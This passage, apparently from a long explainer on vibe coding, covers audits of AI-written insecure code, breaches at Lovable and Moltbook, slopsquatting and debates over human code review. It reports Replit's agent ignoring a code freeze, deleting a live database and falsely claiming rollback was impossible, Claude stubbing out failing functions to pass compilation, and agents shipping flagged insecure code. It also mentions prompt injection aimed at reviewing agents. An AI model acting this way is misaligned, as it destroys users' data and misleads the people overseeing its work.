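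The smallest applications, up to 5,000 lines, averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each and the largest, above 20,000 lines, averaged 12.4, but the smallest had almost four times as many per 1,000 lines. The whole sample had 0.41 per 1,000 lines. That is close to SWE-chat's 0.47, but the 0.41 counts attacks that work, while SWE-chat's figure counts patterns flagged by a scanner.

### How the flaws got in

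Two of the researchers also read the code, comments and commit history behind every flaw and sorted the flaws by how they had arisen.

| How the flaw arose | Vulnerabilities | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned a security rule and the agent didn't apply it | 658 (55.5%) | 58% |
| The agent built something fit only for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) | 79% |
| The agent protected one part of the program and not the others | 110 (9.3%) | 66% |
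| The agent removed a visible error by weakening a protection | 100 (8.4%) | 77% |
| The agent left a security step to the user, who didn't take it | 72 (6.1%) | 67% |
| The agent left a placeholder and never replaced it | 50 (4.2%) | 90% |
| The agent relied on a function or fact that doesn't exist | 13 (1.1%) | – |
| The instructions themselves were unsafe | 9 (0.8%) | 100% |

The first row is the same problem as the download page. The other rows are more interesting for people who don't read code, because many of these flaws are written in plain English in the files.

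In one live application, the login route looks up the user by email address and then lets them in. A comment in the code states that the password check will follow once the database has a field for passwords, with the note "For now, just log them in." Anyone who knows a customer's email address can log in as that customer. An owner who tests the login with his own address and password gets in, as he expects. He could have found the fault by entering a wrong password or by searching the files for "TODO".

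Another application passes its users' access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, through a function called `encrypt` before storing them. The function only encodes them in Base64, which anyone can reverse, and a comment in the code describes this as insecure encryption for a quick demo. In a third, the agent added a key check to a new group of addresses and left 11 older ones open. In a fourth, it called an encryption function that doesn't exist in Node.js, the software running the site. The surrounding code caught the resulting error, and the application carried on without encrypting anything. A crash would have been safer, because somebody would have noticed.

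Deng and colleagues then tested whether newer models would make the same mistakes. They picked 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request of the kind a non-expert would write, and every other condition changed one thing.

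| What changed | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7% |
| The request asked for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| The agent had a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| The request asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The request asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model | 39.5% |
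| The request was detailed and technical | 45.7% |

Every task had already led to a flaw once, so these rates are higher than ordinary requests would give, and the differences between the rows matter more than the rates themselves. Asking the agent to review its own changes, which some people rely on, did almost nothing. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, probably because it told the agent that the result was not a demonstration. The detailed request did worst. According to Deng and colleagues, the agents followed the technical instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security, so a vibe coder who pastes in a specification he doesn't understand may be worse off than one who just describes what he wants.

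In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent flagged the risk in a warning or comment but delivered the insecure code anyway. Such a warning can lead to a fix only if a developer reads it.

The outcome also varied by chance. In 22% of the combinations of task and condition, the flaw came back in some of the three identical runs but not in others. A safe result on one feature is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe.

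### Lovable: a database open to visitors

Three well-documented failures show what can happen when strangers encounter code that nobody has read. The earliest involved Lovable. Applications built with Lovable run mostly in the visitor's browser, which talks directly to a database hosted by Supabase. The browser identifies the application with a key that is public by design. The data is protected by row-level security, a set of database rules that decide who may read or change each row. If nobody writes those rules, anyone can use the public key to read or change all the data.

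On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer looked at the network traffic of Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Changing one request returned the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses (Palmer 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried the same change on each. It worked on 303 web addresses in 170 projects, about 10% of those tested. Some returned phone numbers, payment details or the developers' own keys to other services. The script didn't log in or go past the home page, so the true share was probably higher.

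Palmer worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so there is reason for caution about the account of how Lovable responded. But the technical findings are specific enough to check, and an engineer at another company independently published the same flaw in April.

Lovable added a security scan that month. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was right. In May, Palmer went back to Linkable. The rules now seemed to work for logged-in users, but removing the login details from the request bypassed them. Palmer could then add a record marked "paid" without paying.

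The skipped check was a test as a second user or, in this case, without logging in. One request sent while logged out would have exposed the fault on any of the 170 sites. A reviewer would also have found it by opening the database settings and asking who was supposed to read each table.

It is disputed who should have checked the database rules. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records the flaw along with Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application. Many of those customers chose Lovable because they couldn't write an application themselves, so they were poorly placed to check a database rule.

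The problem persists. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that researchers examined 159,041 Lovable applications and found about 4,000 that leaked data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. That is 2.5%, compared with 10% in Palmer's scan, but the samples and methods differ too much to show an improvement. The count is best treated as approximate because Ganglani is reporting other people's research.

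### Replit: a deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. The agent still ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Lemkin then asked the agent what had happened. It replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. News reports called this a confession, but the model generated the explanation afterwards in answer to a question, so it is poor evidence of why the model ran the commands. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, and he recovered the data himself. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covers database changes as well as code. Claude made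 the same kind of error in Leith's logs when it explained away a missing file.

The damage came from a command, not from anything in a diff, so reading the code would not have prevented it. Nobody had to approve a command before it could touch live data, and the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could break. Separate databases for development and real customers would have made the mistake harmless. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun separating the two automatically, improving rollbacks and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

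Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. For somebody who doesn't read code, the agent's account is often the only description of what the program has done. Lemkin was lucky that this claim was easy to test.

### Moltbook: the same fault a year later

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment while people watch, became famous within days in early 2026. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written any of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how Wiz researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found its Supabase key in the code that the site sends to every browser.

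As with Lovable, the visible key would have been harmless if the database had row-level security, but it had none. Anyone could read 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Each token gave full control of an agent's account, and some messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the flaw also exposed users outside the site. Visitors could also rewrite any post, and because other agents read the posts and might act on them, a planted instruction could have spread.

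Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the first tables within an hour and a half. That fix blocked reading but not writing, which the researchers discovered by changing a post. After a second and third round of repairs, they found more open tables, one of them holding 29,000 email addresses. The last fix came about three hours after the first report. Each repair dealt with what the researchers had just reported. The shop owner handled his time-zone bug the same way, but here outsiders who understood the database were looking for problems.

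A single request without a login would also have caught the flaw in Moltbook. Trying out the site could not have revealed it, because the site worked for its users. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that it was "a very simple exposure" that Wiz had also found in many other vibe-coded applications.

### Packages that don't exist

The last risk comes from packages, which are bundles of other people's code that programs rely on. Developers install them by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code also writes the names of the packages that code needs, and because it produces likely text, it sometimes produces a likely name for a package that nobody has published.

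Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. Usually this does no harm, because the installation fails, the user or the agent sees the error, and the agent picks something else. But anyone with an email address can publish a package, and the registries don't review new packages first. An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the package names it invents, and publish malicious packages under those names. When the model later suggests one of those names to somebody else, the package installs without the error that would have revealed the model's mistake, and the attacker's code runs on that person's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

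*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often current models invent package names. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 answered about 40,000 programming questions each, and Churilov checked every package name against the live registries in November. The share of packages mentioned that did not exist when the models answered ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Earlier versions of the paper reported higher figures because they counted some correct names as invented.

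Commercial models have barely improved since a comparable 2024 study, in which they averaged 5.2%. Open-weight models averaged 21.7% in that study and have since caught up. The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach users of several AI companies.

Attackers seem to have made little use of invented package names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered within about six months, and only one of those is known to have carried malware. Churilov's list of names had become public by accident in April, with no detectable effect on registrations. If 4% of package mentions are invented and 1% of those names later get registered, roughly one mention in 2,500 points to a package that appeared after the model made up its name. This estimate assumes that attackers choose names at random, but a sensible attacker would choose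 the names that models repeat most. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

These were single answers from models without tools. On 100 programming tasks, TrendAI found that agents with web search invented fewer names than models without it, but still invented some. The models without search rarely invented names on simple tasks, but produced two to four at a time if a request combined several unfamiliar libraries.

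A developer who reads the diff has a fair chance of checking an unfamiliar package, and can see on the registry if it is only a week old and has no users. A vibe coder never sees the package's name, but an automated rule can refuse any package that is very new or not on an approved list. The rule has to run before installation, because a malicious package can run its code during installation.

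## When it is acceptable to leave code unread

Few people defend what happened at Moltbook, where nobody had checked a database full of strangers' data. People disagree about more ordinary code, such as an internal tool, a web endpoint similar to dozens of existing ones, or a translation of a program that already works. Programmers have proposed several rules for how much of it a person must read.

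### Commit nothing you can't explain

Willison's 2025 rule for production code was never to commit anything he couldn't explain to somebody else, which requires more than reading it. Someone explaining the download page would have to say who can receive the file when they reached the line that sends it. Willison based the rule on his view that the job is to produce code that demonstrably works, that other people can understand, and that supports further development. Tests check only the first of these requirements.

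The objection to reading all the code is its volume. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, asks what else breaks when a developer goes from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. At ten minutes for 77 lines, the limit in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, reading 2,000 lines takes more than four hours, not counting the time needed to explain them.

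A developer who follows the rule therefore gives up much of the speed. Developers who only claim to follow it approve code they haven't understood, as reviewers probably did at the company that doubled its output. Such an approval may be worse than none, because colleagues assume somebody has checked the code. The rule works only if a team lets it limit how much code gets merged.

### Let the stakes decide

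Willison never meant his rule to apply to all code. In the same 2025 post, he encouraged people to vibe code low-stakes projects and listed what raises the stakes: other users, passwords and keys, private data, heavy traffic to other people's services, and paid services without a spending limit, which had left some vibe coders with bills of thousands of dollars. In 2026 he told people to "go ahead" if bugs in a personal tool would hurt only its author, but called vibe coding software for other people "grossly irresponsible".

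This directs the reading to where errors would do the most harm, but the stakes can change after the decision. Suppose the shop owner vibe codes a page for tracking his own orders. A few months later he gives his assistant a login, then lets regular customers look up their orders. The old code hasn't changed, and neither step feels like publishing software. Something similar probably happened with many of the live applications in Deng and colleagues' audit whose code was fit only for a demonstration.

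A better version of the rule ties reading the code to specific events, such as the first user other than the author, the first stored personal record or the first secret key. Willison's advice for beginners is stricter and relies less on memory. He recommends starting in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do. When he wrote, Anthropic's Claude Artifacts ran generated programs in a locked frame inside the browser, where they could load only approved libraries and couldn't contact other sites. An order tracker built there can't become a public shop unless its author moves it out of the sandbox, which the author will notice doing.

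It can also be hard to tell whether a bug would hurt only the script's author. An unread script on a work laptop can access whatever the laptop can, including the employer's systems.

### Treat the agent like another team

By May 2026 Willison himself had drifted away from both rules and no longer reviewed every line that agents wrote, even for production. If he asked Claude Code for a web address that runs a database query and returns the results, he wrote, "it's just going to do it right". He compared this with his time as an engineering manager. When another team handed over a service for resizing images, he read its documentation, resized some images and looked at the code only if something went wrong.

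He also named the weak points of the comparison. Unlike a human team, Claude Code has no reputation to lose and can't take responsibility for its work. And every time unchecked code turns out to be right, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. He called this "normalization of deviance", meaning the gradual acceptance of a departure from good practice because nothing has gone wrong yet.

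Another team has also normally read its own code, while nobody may have read the agent's. A run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. If 3% of an agent's changes were faulty, 100 good ones in a row would still happen about one time in 20, and that assumes the developer would notice every failure. Anyone can see that an image has come out badly, but a web address that returns query results can seem to work perfectly while it also returns data to people who shouldn't have access. The download page has this fault, and the agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark were weak at access control.

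Willison now gives more weight to use than to tests and documentation, because in half an hour he can generate a project with a hundred commits, a beautiful readme and comprehensive tests. He would rather see that somebody has used the program every day for two weeks. Daily use exposes faults that bother users, but it didn't expose Moltbook's open database. Leaving agents' code unread is therefore safest where mistakes are visible and the code doesn't control who may see or change data. A developer can still read the code that controls permissions.

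### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring people to review most changes. Code review, on this account, is meant to find defects, enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus claims that agents can do all four more cheaply, because they can read the whole file, its history and the tests, fix the problems they find, and write explanations when a change is merged.

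Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Reviewers approve the code because it looks plausible and consistent and the tests pass, but they can't see its errors without running it or tracing data through it. Reviewers' capacity also doesn't grow with the agents' output, so the queue gets longer and the reviews get worse.

Monperrus concludes that for routine changes, the time and delay of human review already outweigh its benefit. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day for it. As agents improve, fewer defects remain that only a person would find, but human review takes as long as before.

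Every proposed merge would go through an automatic pipeline instead of needing a colleague's approval. The pipeline would set thresholds for test coverage, security scans and style checks, and require sign-off from an agent that didn't write the code. Several reviewing agents, possibly running different models, would have to agree, though they could also report uncertainty. A specialised model would check security. People would write precise requirements and deal with whatever the agents flagged. They would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

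The claim about rubber-stamping fits what happened at the company that doubled its output. The claim that agents can take over is less well supported. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and the evidence on agents as reviewers comes largely from systems of 2022 and 2023, though newer results, such as Claude Opus 5's in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, are stronger. Monperrus also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Opus 5 needed several minutes for each review, and Claude's findings in Zietsman's experiments sometimes varied between identical runs.

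Requiring several agents to agree also helps less than one might expect. In Shen and colleagues' test, two Claude models accepted largely the same wrong patches, though models from different companies may share fewer mistakes. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and that an attacker can hide instructions to a reviewing agent in a pull request. No complete defence against such instructions exists yet.

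The conclusion of Monperrus's paper makes an exception for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to", which people should keep reviewing. This exception weakens the argument more than any of these results. Examples of such requirements are the shop's time zone and the rule that each document belongs to one user. Nobody can pick out these changes by reading the code, because the requirement isn't in it. To apply the exception, somebody who knows the business has to consider every change, at least by asking what it lets each kind of user do.

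### Understanding and responsibility

Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which found that code review was mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable, so much of the case for review holds even if reviewers miss bugs. Monperrus expects agents to take over this work by writing explanations and updating documentation, but concedes that teams may lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

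In July 2026, Willison quoted an opposing view from the programmer Armin Ronacher, who wrote that some of the slowness of the old way of working was useful because it passed one person's understanding to another. "This friction synchronizes people," he wrote. An explanation that nobody has to read can't do this. In the Anthropic trial with the Trio library, developers who delegated the whole job to the assistant learned little, although they could have asked it to explain anything.

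*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code. Agents work from specifications and scenarios until the result satisfies both. The team began with three engineers in July 2025 and had working demonstrations by October.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this software's behavior is hard to trace to a responsible person. No human reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the replica it ran against, yet existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work.

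Monperrus responds to this kind of objection by arguing that ethical scrutiny belongs in setting requirements and in monitoring the software after release. That may be right, since an executive can be responsible for a product without having read its code. But whoever is responsible for the software needs reason to believe it is safe. A scenario written by a person gives them some reason, because it states what the software should do and was not produced by the model. If agents also write the tests and scenarios, they can repeat their own misunderstanding at every stage, as in the Los Angeles example.

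### The Bun rewrite

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is a large test of these positions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had Claude translate the whole program into Rust. He has an interest in the outcome because he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that a rewrite would take three engineers about a year. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite instead.

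He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Agents then recorded how long each data field's memory had to last. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. One copy wrote the code, and two others looked for reasons it was wrong without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms. This took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

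Sumner read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original, but he couldn't have read all of the million added lines. He mostly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When Claude got code to compile by replacing the failing functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem went away within hours. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an analysis made with AI agents, reports that no person formally approved the pull request.

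The tests replaced much of the checking that people would otherwise have done by reading the code. They are written in TypeScript and test Bun from the outside, so the same suite could check both versions. On Linux the suite has more than 60,000 tests, about one for every nine lines of Zig. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

Kelley (2026) asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anybody should trust this test suite with a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but the question is a good one. Part of the answer is that the tests only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler checked for many of the kinds of memory error they had missed. However, about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer has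 to guarantee memory safety.

Kelley is right, and the suite did miss things. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside an assertion (a check that a condition holds) always ran in Zig. Rust removes that kind of assertion from the released program, so the line no longer ran there, which broke part of Bun's live reloading. Someone comparing the two versions side by side could easily have missed this.

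Reading the code would probably have caught another bug because, as with the login route that skipped the password check, a comment in the file pointed to the problem. An agent had set a limit to 64 where the original used up to 2,048, with a comment marking the number as a placeholder until a later phase. Nobody replaced it. The lower number cut how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit that limit.

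Much of the checking also came after the 11 days. Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge. According to michaellady, one round of repairs covered 36 security findings and left out three automatic fixes that turned out to be faulty. Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the $165,000 excludes this later work and the machines that ran the tests. The first stable release with the Rust code came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (Bun, 2026).

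The new version was in heavy use before then. Claude Code had run on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Prisma, which makes database tools, ran the same script on both versions. Memory use grew on the old version until the system killed the program, but levelled off at about 118 megabytes on the new one. Sumner also counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. This is a good result for a million lines that nobody had read in full, although Sumner's count of 19 covers only faults that somebody had noticed in the first eight weeks.

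Comprehension debt may take longer to cause trouble. Liu (2026) objects that whoever debugs Bun six months later will face a system that no one has ever truly understood. Sumner replies that the translation keeps the old structure, so anyone who knew the Zig code can follow the Rust. His argument is convincing for the code as merged, but less so as agents add to it. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

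### Software without an old version

Whether others can repeat this depends on what they start with. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

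A port has an unusually clear standard for correct behavior, which is the original program. If two agents disagree about what Bun should do with a malformed file, they can read or run the Zig code, even if nobody ever wrote down the answer. The discount code feature has no old version to consult, so its tests must come from the same incomplete request as the code. Willison (2025) adds in *Vibe engineering* that without a good test suite, an agent may claim that something works without having tested it, and any change can break an unrelated feature unnoticed.

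New software can have part of Bun's advantage where somebody outside the project has already defined the right answer. A program that reads a standard file format can often be tested against published examples, and a new payroll calculation can run beside the old spreadsheet for a month. A developer could reasonably leave much of that code unread. A shop also has many rules that exist only in the owner's head, and a person still has to write these down as scenarios or look for them in the code.

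### What open-source projects ask of contributors

When contributors to open-source projects submit code they haven't read, maintainers have to check it. Willison, in *Anti-patterns*, tells developers not to file pull requests with code they haven't reviewed, because that leaves the real work to the maintainers, who "could have prompted an agent themselves". McQuaid (2026) agrees but allows an exception among coworkers, who may sometimes explain how they tested a one-time script and why it doesn't need a review.

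Some projects refuse model-written code. According to Willison, the database project SQLite added a file for coding agents stating that the project does not accept agentic code. Its developers will look at a concise, well-written pull request as a proof of concept and then rewrite the change themselves. Zig has a zero-tolerance policy on model-written code, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026) that this was one reason for Bun's move to Rust. Bun's team relied heavily on AI, couldn't get its improvements into Zig, and would have had to maintain its own version of the compiler.

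A project can also refuse to depend on unread code. Backlist's *yt-dlp deprecates Bun support after the Rust rewrite* (2026), a summary of a post on X, reports that the video downloader yt-dlp began phasing out support for Bun in May, before there was much evidence about the new version either way. The reasons given were that Bun's Rust rewrite was "vibe coded" and that yt-dlp was concerned about supply-chain attacks, which reach users through software a program relies on.

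Bans and disclosure rules are hard to enforce because an agent's commit often carries only the developer's name. Given Singh and colleagues' result, disclosure probably won't change what reviewers accept, but it helps later when somebody has to trace a vulnerability to its origin and look for others like it. If a project requires contributors to have read and tested their code and to answer questions about it, maintainers can at least check by asking why the code works as it does, and close the pull request if the contributor can't say. SQLite's approach doesn't depend on the contributor's honesty, but its developers have to write every accepted change themselves.
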